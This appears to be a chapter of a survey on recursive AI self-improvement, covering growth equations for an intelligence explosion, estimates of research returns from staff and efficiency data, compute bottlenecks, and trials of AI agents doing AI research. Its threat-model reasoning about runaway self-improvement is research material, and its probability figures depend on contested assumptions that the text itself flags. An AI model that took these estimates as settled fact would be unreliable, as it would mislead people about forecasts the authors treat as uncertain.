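$c$ is the size of the computer science community, including machines, and starts at 1. $x$ is the computing power that a dollar buys, $R$ is yearly spending on artificial researchers and $a$ is a constant. In the first equation, a given budget adds more researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Computing costs were halving every four years at the time, so when artificial researchers double the community, the halving time drops to two years.

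These equations omit both of the effects that slow growth in Jones's model. Once $c$ is large, it grows with an exponent of 2, the value of $1 + \lambda - \beta$ when $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0. With a budget that could buy a tenth of the original community in the first year, $c$ becomes infinite after 11.1 years. A budget ten times larger shortens this to 4.6 years, and one ten times smaller lengthens it to 21.5. Solomonoff expected hardware to be cheap enough for the process to start in about 2025, if the software existed by then, so $c$ would become infinite in 2036.

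He didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid as they approach it. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within those 11 years. In his equations, the community reaches a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before the infinity, so this more cautious forecast also depends on the equations holding almost up to that point.

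### Growth between exponential and singular

In the simple equation, growth that is faster than exponential is always singular. Ord shows that this is a side effect of using a power of $A$. In general the speed of improvement can be any function of capability, $\dot{A} = f(A)$. A small gain $dA$ then takes a time of $dA/f(A)$, and adding up these times gives the date of the infinity:

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

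If the sum is finite, growth is singular. If it is infinite, capability never gets there, even if it grows faster than any exponential.

The standard example of the second kind is $f(A) = kA \log A$. If capability starts at $A = 2$ and takes a year to double for the first time, it will have doubled three times after two years, seven times after three and 1,023 times after ten, but it always stays finite. From the end of the first year, this curve stays ahead of the singular curve for $p = 1.2$ until less than a thousandth of a second before the singular curve reaches infinity. So for anyone worried about the next few years, the speed of growth matters much more than whether it is mathematically singular.

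Such growth could occur if $A$ is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's output rises with the logarithm of $A$, because they learn a little from each other. Ord considers this possible but fragile, since either of Jones's brakes could cancel the effect.

Because the integral runs over every level of capability up to infinity, measurements over a finite range cannot establish or rule out a singularity without an assumption about the rest of the curve. For example, if a measure of intelligence grew 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and this pattern continued forever, there would be no singularity, even though the first three months look like the beginning of one.

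### Rounds that take time

In a differential equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers must design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite in a finite time.

If capability $A$ grows according to $\dot{A} = A^2$ from a starting value of 1, it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If $A$ instead increases by $A^2$ in rounds that each last one unit, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. This growth is explosive by ordinary standards, but no growth rule with a fixed generation time can produce a singularity, however steep it is, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

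If rounds can get shorter, a singularity becomes possible again. Let $T_n$ be the length of the $n$th round and $\Delta A_n$ the capability it adds. Ord's theorem is that growth is singular if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

In words, infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and their total gain must have no upper limit. If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds have happened by any given date. If the second fails, capability stays below some level however many rounds there are.

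The speed explosion that Chalmers describes, which Ord traces to Solomonoff, meets both conditions. Its rounds take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, adding up to 4 years, while computing speed grows without limit.

Easily meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. If the $n$th round takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years, the total is finite, about 100 years, and a gain of only $1/n$ per round is enough for a singularity. This second example is physically absurd, though, because halfway through those 100 years, when capability has risen by only about 70 units, a round has to finish in the time light takes to cross a small atomic nucleus.

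Real generation times probably have a minimum well above zero. In Ord's examples, a loop takes seconds if an AI system rewrites the software around itself, months if it requires a better training process, and decades if it requires a successor to today's chip-printing technology. He expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements soon because they leave most of the system unchanged.

A minimum generation time rules out a singularity but still allows very fast growth. If each round improves capability by 10% and the generation time falls from a year to a week, growth rises from 10% a year to about 140-fold a year. Ord thinks an explosion would plausibly begin with faster-than-exponential growth while the rounds get shorter, continue with steady exponential growth once they reach their minimum length, and then level off.

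The theorem treats AI research as a series of separate rounds, whereas companies run many overlapping projects. However, a continuous equation in which improvements take effect after a fixed delay can't produce a singularity either.

### Why the equations can't show where growth stops

Every singular model has to fail before it reaches infinity. In the halving example, the 30th round lasts about an eighth of a second, and machines would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in that time. Even if they could, physical limits on memory and speed would stop the process after finitely many doublings.

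The equations don't determine which obstacle comes first. A modeller can add a term that slows growth near some ceiling, but has to choose the height of the ceiling from outside the model. Early growth gives little evidence of that height. With $p = 1.2$, growth reaches a thousand times the starting level after 5.8 years, a million times after 7.2 and a billion times after 7.6. If these were three possible ceilings, the growth curves would be nearly the same for most of the first five years.

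Lowering the exponent doesn't produce a plateau either. With $p = 0.8$, capability still passes every level eventually, because returns under a power law diminish but never reach zero. Ord lists several limits that could stop real growth, including those of neural networks, training data or intelligence itself. Growth could also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI system that began the process. Defenders of these models claim only that the models fit part of the growth path, and a part covering ten doublings would be enough to matter.

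### Chalmers's argument and Yudkowsky's curves

The models assume that better systems speed up research by a stable exponent, and philosophers have argued about whether there is any reason to believe this. Chalmers sets out the case for superintelligence in three steps. First, people will build machines of human-level intelligence, if only by emulating a brain. Next, they will build machines more intelligent than any human, because most methods of building AI can be extended. Improving a learning algorithm, for example, should produce a smarter machine. Brain emulation is an exception, because a more exact copy of a brain would be no smarter than the brain. Finally, those machines will lead to others as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

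The last step depends on the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better designers. This would give at least a constant percentage gain per generation, which meets the second of Ord's conditions, but it does not determine how long each generation takes.

Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. It works if one ability, such as programming, increases the power to build systems with more of that ability, and if other abilities that people care about rise with it. He leaves open how much those other abilities would rise, and an explosion in programming skill might do little for wisdom.

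His brief evidence for proportionality is that small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, and that it concerns design ability rather than intelligence. This criticism of the evidence is right, because a single case can't establish an exponent over dozens of rounds, but it doesn't show that the exponent is below 1.

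In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a system improves when it puts its computing power, speed and better algorithms into further improvement. People had drawn opposite lessons from chess programs, the progress of computer chips and the evolution of human ancestors. To move the debate beyond such examples, he asked each side to state its view as a return-on-investment curve and to say which curves history had already ruled out.

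The function $f(A)$ is a curve of this kind, so the later growth models carry out part of his proposal. They also show that historical data can't fully determine the curve. The data can rule out curves that don't fit the range of capability already covered, but two curves that agree over that range can differ completely above it.

### Diminishing returns

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest discoveries are made first, and even a more capable researcher is left with the harder ones. For example, between 1971 and 1991, spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

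Modellers can answer that Jones's equation already includes this effect as $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same percentage improvement takes 32 times as much useful research after ten doublings of efficiency. But the AI workforce is then 1,024 times larger, and with $\lambda = 0.7$ it does 128 times as much useful research. Progress is therefore 128/32, or four, times as fast as at the start.

Thorstad's own example of computer chips supports the modellers. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research productivity fell 18-fold. This means research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort produced roughly five doublings of output. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, these returns would have been high enough for progress to accelerate. Nobody knows whether AI software is similar, and the calculation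 assumes that $\lambda$ and $\beta$ stay constant over many doublings, which Thorstad doubts.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that most existing self-improvement loops level off, in one case after only a few rounds of a model criticising and revising its own answers. They connect this with the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a critical level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex ones. The pattern is evidence of diminishing returns, but mainly for loops that adjust a finished model, which Ord also expects to saturate. It is weaker evidence about loops in which AI systems help to train their successors.

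The computer scientist Drew McDermott put the objection mathematically, pointing out that gains which shrink exponentially add up to a finite total. Chalmers answered that his argument counts a system as a new generation only if it improves on the last by at least a fixed amount. This makes the argument valid, but the whole dispute is then about the premise that there will always be another generation.

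Thorstad also holds that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. This demand is fair for the claim that growth will keep accelerating through thirty doublings, but it applies much less to the claim that progress will speed up through three.

### Bottlenecks

A process with many parts can't go faster than its slowest part allows. In Thorstad's example, machines speed up nine-tenths of the work without limit but can't speed up the rest, so the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

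Luuk (2026) reaches a similar limit in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, which models a researcher choosing which hypothesis to test next. In the model, a more intelligent researcher chooses the best available hypothesis more often and guesses at random less often. A researcher who always chooses the best one progresses at most ten times as fast as one who does so a tenth of the time. The length of each test matters more. In the simulations, a researcher who always chose the best hypothesis finished in about 9 units of time when tests were quick and 902 when each test took a hundred times longer.

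The tenfold limit follows largely from the definitions, since nobody can choose better than perfectly and the model assumes a smarter researcher can't invent a faster test. Luuk also accepts that bottlenecks are weaker in purely digital work, which includes much of AI research, although training a large model can be a slow test. Even a tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into a year. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong argument against singular growth but a weak one against a sudden, large acceleration.

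### More computing, modest gains

Thorstad also argues that ability grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million in 50 years, but few people would say that the intelligence of computers grew by as much.

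Part of this depends on the scale, since Elo ratings are logarithmic. More importantly, a labour explosion requires only more researchers, not smarter ones, and efficiency gains supply them directly. But Thorstad still has a good point about superintelligence, because a huge workforce of human-level researchers might find it very hard to build something much more intelligent than themselves.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

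François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, which also includes a body, other people, tools and a culture. Improving the brain alone would therefore soon run into limits set by the other parts. He added that science already improves its own tools, but has needed ever more people and money to keep progressing at a roughly steady pace.

Jones's equation predicts such a record for human science, because better technology doesn't automatically produce more scientists. In the AI loop, better AI automatically adds research labor, so the record of human science doesn't show that the loop would fail.

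Critics pointed to the role of the body and culture in intelligence, and Chalmers replied that builders can supply both. They could give an AI system a robot body and other intelligent systems to interact with. They could also simulate its surroundings along with its brain, though this would take more computing. Surroundings also can't explain everything, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn physics.

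These replies show that machines could have the surroundings that intelligence needs, but not how quickly. Chalmers was defending a timescale of centuries, which is long enough for a machine culture to develop. If each generation of machines had to gather years of experience in the world before it could design a better one, each generation would take at least that long.

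## Fitting the equations to data

In these equations, a few numbers determine whether AI progress would keep speeding up once AI systems did the research. Since 2025, several researchers have tried to estimate them from staff counts, benchmark scores and prices. Their central estimates of the research returns $r$ mostly lie between 0.8 and 2, on both sides of the threshold of 1. A defensible change in one input is often enough to move an estimate across that threshold.

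### Two growth rates

The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is easier to estimate than either of its parts. If technology's percentage growth rate has stayed roughly constant, Jones's equation implies that growing research effort has just offset the growing difficulty of ideas, so $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$, where $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort and $g_A$ that of technology. Hence

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

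If algorithmic efficiency doubled every six months while research effort doubled every twelve, $r$ would be 2.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) measured effort by the number of researchers and collected efficiency figures from several fields. The computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For machine translation it halved every 4 to 6 months, for the board game Go every 4 months and for the video game Dota every 25 days, though these figures come from rougher studies of shorter periods. Outside AI, nearly half of the algorithm families in one survey had barely improved in decades.

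Eth and Davidson gave most weight to language models. The training efficiency of these models had doubled about every 8 months. The cost of running a model of given quality had halved about every 3.6 months, partly because hardware got cheaper and profit margins shrank. They settled on six months for both figures. According to Tadepalli, Eth and Davidson's estimates of $r$ run from 1 to 4.

The estimate of $r$ depends heavily on the field chosen. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have lately doubled about every ten months. Dividing those ten months by a six-month doubling time for efficiency gives an $r$ of 1.6. With the image-recognition figure, $r$ would be 0.6, and with the Dota figure, about 12.

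Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjusted the estimate for limited experimental compute and for AI systems becoming smarter as well as more numerous. They put $r$ between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gave about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. The 60% follows directly from this range, because they spread $r$ evenly over it on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of the distribution above 1. If they had started the range at 0.2, the figure would have been 44%.

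To estimate the size of the acceleration, they also had to choose a ceiling on software efficiency, which they put between a million and $10^{16}$ times the level at full automation. They assumed that $r$ would fall by a fixed amount with each doubling of efficiency until it reached zero at the ceiling. If $r$ starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is $10^{11}$ times the starting level, $r$ drops below 1 after six of the 37 possible doublings. Progress would still be fast at that point, because they expect automation to speed up software research about eightfold at the outset. They estimated a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They describe the calculation as back-of-the-envelope and the distance to the ceiling as a massive uncertainty.

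### Capability and efficiency

These estimates treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research. In his example, no number of first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. An AI system that could already write code and now writes it better has become more efficient.

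A self-sustaining acceleration needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and the slower of the two limits its speed. If only efficiency improves, the people doing the remaining tasks become the bottleneck, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the total amount of automated labour.

The human bottleneck depends on how well extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. If AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks and has unlimited compute, total research can rise by at most a factor of

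$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ measures this substitutability. At $\sigma = 0$, nothing can make up for a missing task, and automating 90% of tasks allows a tenfold increase, as in Thorstad's example. At Tadepalli's main value of 0.61, the same automation allows about a 370-fold increase.

Capability and efficiency each have their own returns, and both must exceed 1:

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} \qquad\qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

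The growth rates in the table are in natural logarithms per year, so 0.69 means doubling every year and 1.10 means tripling.

| Input | Main value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| $g_\nu$, growth of efficiency on fixed tasks | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| $g_R$, growth of research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| $g_h$, growth of METR's 50% time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| $s$, share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
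| $k$, how quickly longer tasks become rarer | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| $\sigma$, substitutability of tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The efficiency returns are estimated at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and the capability returns at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). The capability result is less secure than 3.45 suggests, because the median in the simulations is only 2.01. The median is lower because the ranges for $k$ and $\sigma$ extend further below their main values than above them.

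Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers capability from time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He uses $k$ to describe how working hours are spread over tasks of different lengths. When $k$ is 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work that people still do. That value comes from a fit to just 15 METR tasks longer than four hours, the longest of them 18.5 hours. Fitting all tasks longer than one hour instead gives a $k$ of 0.52, and each doubling automates only 30%.

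The capability condition still holds when any single input is at the unfavourable end of its range. Returns are about 1.4 with $k$ at 0.52 and 1.3 with $\sigma$ at 0. With both values together, they fall to 0.5. A 7% error in either of the efficiency condition's two inputs would eliminate its very small margin.

### What the 49% means

Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and these were the draws that led to an explosion. In 37% only capability grew fast enough, in 7% only efficiency did, and in 7% neither did.

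The 49% is the share of input combinations that lead to an explosion in this model, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of one. The input ranges reflect his choices about which published estimates to include. The model also omits experimental compute, which could stop an acceleration, and the possibility of an AI system with better research judgement than any person, which could strengthen one. Because $r$ doesn't determine $\beta$, the 49% includes cases where the acceleration would be too slow for anyone to notice for years.

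The result depends heavily on how the estimates are weighted. Tadepalli averaged four estimates of efficiency growth, giving half the weight to one based on the cost of running models and a sixth to each of the others. With equal weights, the efficiency returns would be 0.92, and by a rough calculation the efficiency condition would hold in 42% of draws instead of 56%. Without the lowest estimate, the returns would be 1.26 and the condition would hold in about 70% of draws.

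The simulation also understates the disagreement between the four sources. Tadepalli set the spread by averaging the uncertainty each source gives for its own estimate, which leaves out how far apart the estimates are. The lowest estimate, 0.09, is almost six standard deviations below the centre of the resulting distribution, so the simulation almost never draws a value that low.

An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Tadepalli traces 45% of the uncertainty to this input, meaning that learning its true value would remove, on average, 45% of the variance in the yes-or-no outcome. Learning the other five inputs would remove 24%. Removing the remaining 31% requires knowing efficiency growth and the other inputs together, because it comes from how they combine.

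### Why estimates of efficiency growth differ

The next table lists the estimates that Tadepalli and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* draw on. The last column divides each estimate by the same figure for growth in research staff, 0.86.

| What researchers measured | Growth per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in language models that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
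| Initial training of small language models | 1.5-fold | 0.5 |
| Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Initial training at the largest scale | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Initial training of 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running open models at a fixed test score | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 |

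Much of the disagreement is about what counts as progress. The highest figures include later stages of training, which have improved many recent models. The lowest figure comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scale produced a 2,700-fold gain, leaving only a 2.6-fold gain from changes that would help a model of any size.

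If progress accelerated on a fixed stock of chips, the low figure could be the relevant one, since nobody would be moving to larger scales. But developers may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected larger budgets. With fixed chips, they would have a reason to look for different methods, and nobody knows how many there are to find.

A company's supply of AI researchers depends on the cost of running them, but most of these estimates are for training. The only estimate for running costs uses the prices of a few open models from April 2024 to November 2025. Prices are a poor guide to efficiency because hardware costs, profit margins and competition also affect them. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test, and Tadepalli's source attributes only about a threefold fall a year to better algorithms.

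Research effort is almost as hard to measure. Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading companies, which is about 2.4-fold a year. Using research and engineering staff in the whole sector, which grew by only 23% a year, would raise the efficiency returns to 4.4. Counting experimental compute as part of the effort lowers them to 0.8. Other published estimates of $r$ include 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, and they differ because they combine different fields and measures.

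### Multiplying around the loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues avoid having to describe how AI and human labour combine. They ask only how strongly each step of the loop responds to the one before. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Where one change leads to another, elasticities multiply, so a weak link weakens the whole loop. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

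$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first factor is the returns to research. The second, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is how much research effort rises with AI capability, and the third, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency.

They set the first factor to 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. For the third, they use data on the ECI and training compute, which suggest that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. With these values, doubling cumulative research effort doubles efficiency, which adds about 4.5 ECI points. To keep the pace, those points have to double research effort again, so each point must raise it by about 15% (nearer 17% with compounding).

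The team could only roughly estimate the actual gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity gain in a survey published with a third model, Claude Mythos Preview. The team considers that figure very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is only 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

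The latest gains could still exceed the 15% threshold even though the average is 9%. The team thinks the effect of each point has been growing. If it had risen steadily from zero over the 16 points, the last one would have added about 17%. If engineers had actually become only twice as productive, the last point would have added 9% with the same steady rise.

The threshold also depends on efficiency growth. If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall from 15% to 7%, below the estimated 9%. But faster efficiency growth also implies that each doubling of effective compute added fewer ECI points. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 45-fold. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, so each doubling would have added 2.5 points instead of 4.5, and the threshold would be about 13%.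 The same calculation with threefold efficiency growth gives 19%. The finding that the average gain has been too small to sustain an acceleration is therefore less sensitive to efficiency growth than one would expect from the wide range of efficiency estimates, as long as most of the rise in the ECI came from effective compute.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The team distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The loop needs only the narrow ones. Algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while broad capabilities improved at an ordinary pace, for example if AI systems became superhuman at tuning algorithms but there was too little data to train them for other work. The team considers a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, mainly in fields where results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics.

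A narrow acceleration would also bring in less money. The team describes a second, slower loop in which better AI raises revenue or national income, and part of that money pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. This loop depends on broad capabilities. The 15% threshold excludes it because the calculation holds training compute fixed. Growing budgets could therefore speed up AI progress even if the research loop is too weak to sustain itself.

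Even within AI research, progress may come in spurts. If AI can improve only one of two training processes that each use half of the compute, total efficiency can at most double. Some parts of the work are also close to their limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

Both calibrations leave open whether a shortage of experimental compute would stop the loop. Researchers usually have to train a model to test an idea, and a company that adds a million AI researchers without adding chips can't run more experiments of the same size. It might still learn more from the same chips by designing experiments more carefully or by testing ideas on small models and extrapolating.

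Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. This is the percentage by which a company that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for fixed compute, and the loop accelerates when $r$ is also above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute eventually limits progress however many researchers there are. The loop could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find over time, in which case human researchers would already have been enough to start an explosion.

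The two versions of the model give opposite answers. The elasticity was 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when the input was all research compute, and −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when the input was the number of experiments near the scale of the largest current models. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The results differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment at the largest scale became more expensive.

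The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They didn't know how much compute any company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, in the ratio to be explained and as an explanatory variable. So that version's near-perfect fit ($R^2 = 0.98$) is weak evidence for it.

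The first version is also less secure than it looks. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different years, with DeepMind alone and with other measures. In most cases the elasticity stayed well above 1, but when they changed how they calculated the price of compute, it fell to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which is the critical threshold in their own theory.

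Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, a compromise in which fixed compute lowers $r$ without capping progress. Tadepalli's $\sigma$ concerns how AI labour replaces human labour on different tasks, so the 49% isn't evidence either way on the question about experiments.

### What the past can't separate

Some of these problems come from secrecy about research inputs. For OpenAI in 2024, one estimate is that final training runs used only 10% of research and development compute, whereas the report behind Whitfill and Wu's assumption put research spending at a third of training spending. The two sources may define research differently, but outsiders can't check.

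Complete records would still leave a harder problem, because compute and ideas grew together. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the part of a capability gain that extra compute doesn't explain. Cunningham's team shows what can go wrong with two simple equations, where $A$ is the quality of algorithms, $T$ is training compute and $C$ is capability:

$$C = A \times T \qquad\qquad C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

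If $A$ and $T$ both start at 1 and rise tenfold, capability rises a hundredfold under either equation, so data from a period when both inputs grew at the same rate fit the two equations equally well. But if compute then stops growing and algorithms improve tenfold again, capability rises tenfold under the first equation and doesn't change under the second.

The formula $r = g_A/g_R$ also assumes steady growth, which may no longer hold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than staff numbers, while most of the efficiency estimates end before 2025. If progress is speeding up, the formula underestimates $r$, because efficiency growth hasn't yet caught up with the extra effort.

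Finally, all the estimates of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ come from human-led research. Thousands of copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than people do, which would lower $\lambda$, or coordinate better, which would raise it. Cunningham's team avoids this problem by assuming that human and AI effort add up to a single quantity that affects progress the same way whatever its source. This assumption makes the calculation possible, but no historical data can test it.

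### What the researchers want to know

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists data that AI companies could realistically share:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, including later stages of training, and efficiency estimates at several scales
- staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately
- compute spent on experiments and on running AI for research, by area and over time
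- total research spending, with an index of input prices to correct for inflation
- the share of technical advances that AI systems produced, and how well these systems do on real training problems

Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each. Tadepalli could have used such a list to measure capability directly, but Anthropic published only overall shares, so he had to rely on time horizons.

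An experiment could separate the effects of inputs that have always grown together. A company could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute, then compare their progress. Because that is expensive, Cunningham's team suggests asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A company could also run the experiment with AI agents instead of people, which would cost less and measure the kind of labour the forecasts are about.

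## Tests of how much AI speeds up AI research

An ideal test of the feedback loop would compare the progress of two identical AI companies over a year, only one of which could use AI tools. In practice, researchers have handed whole projects to AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser or code editor), timed agents on small, well-defined problems and asked staff how much the tools help them.

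### Unpublished questions, graded by their authors

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a research paper that isn't public yet and has to answer it without seeing the paper. The researchers who wrote the paper then grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

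The team took two questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The first was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers set during training. The second was how to build an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data differ from the old in a way that makes the predictions worse, and stay silent when the difference is harmless.

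Both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credits for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the papers also wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets. The team intervened to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by 24 hours (included in the six days) and ask for a more readable rewrite.

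The graders rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1. The agents handled the engineering well, debugging rented processors and running hundreds of experiments by themselves. This surprised the team's collaborators, since 9 of the 11 had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

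The agents did badly once those hypotheses ran into trouble. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked well and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its grader called "a huge leap". When AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, they narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

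To test whether the model or its software had caused the poor results, the team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a more realistic dataset, but again its experiments were too small and it contributed nothing new. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all the money in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused.

### How much two rejections can show

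Two questions are a small sample. Agents that could write an acceptable paper on half of all such questions would still fail on both about a quarter of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, two failures rule out only success rates above 78%. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%. At that rate, two failures in a row happen about half the time, so the verdicts alone shouldn't have changed their minds much.

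The records of the agents' work are more informative. The same faults appeared in all five runs, including two pilot runs, and persisted after the team added instructions to prevent them. For example, after the team told the agents to explore for longer before choosing an approach, the personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The repeated faults are good evidence of a weakness in these models, but they don't show how often it would ruin a project.

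The comparison also lacks a human control, because nobody gave a skilled researcher six days and $3,000 to answer the same questions. The original authors had taken months. Good human papers are often rejected too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. Kirgis and colleagues answer that more time wouldn't have helped the agents, because the graders mainly objected to their choice of experiments and their reasoning. That is plausible, since the agents didn't use the time and money they had, but people working to the same deadline might also have taken shortcuts.

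The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the questions. The paper discloses that some of its core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Its co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or stuck with an early idea. Two-thirds of the collaborators surveyed thought that limits of the agent software might explain a failed run.

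A single round can't show how fast agents are improving. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models, and a series of results on fresh questions would be much more useful for forecasting. The first round missed the strongest model of its time because Anthropic had limited Claude Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research.

### Research with a score to beat

Agents do far better when they have a numerical score to improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project on whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. On the project's scale, 0% is what the weak supervisor achieves alone and 100% is what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing.

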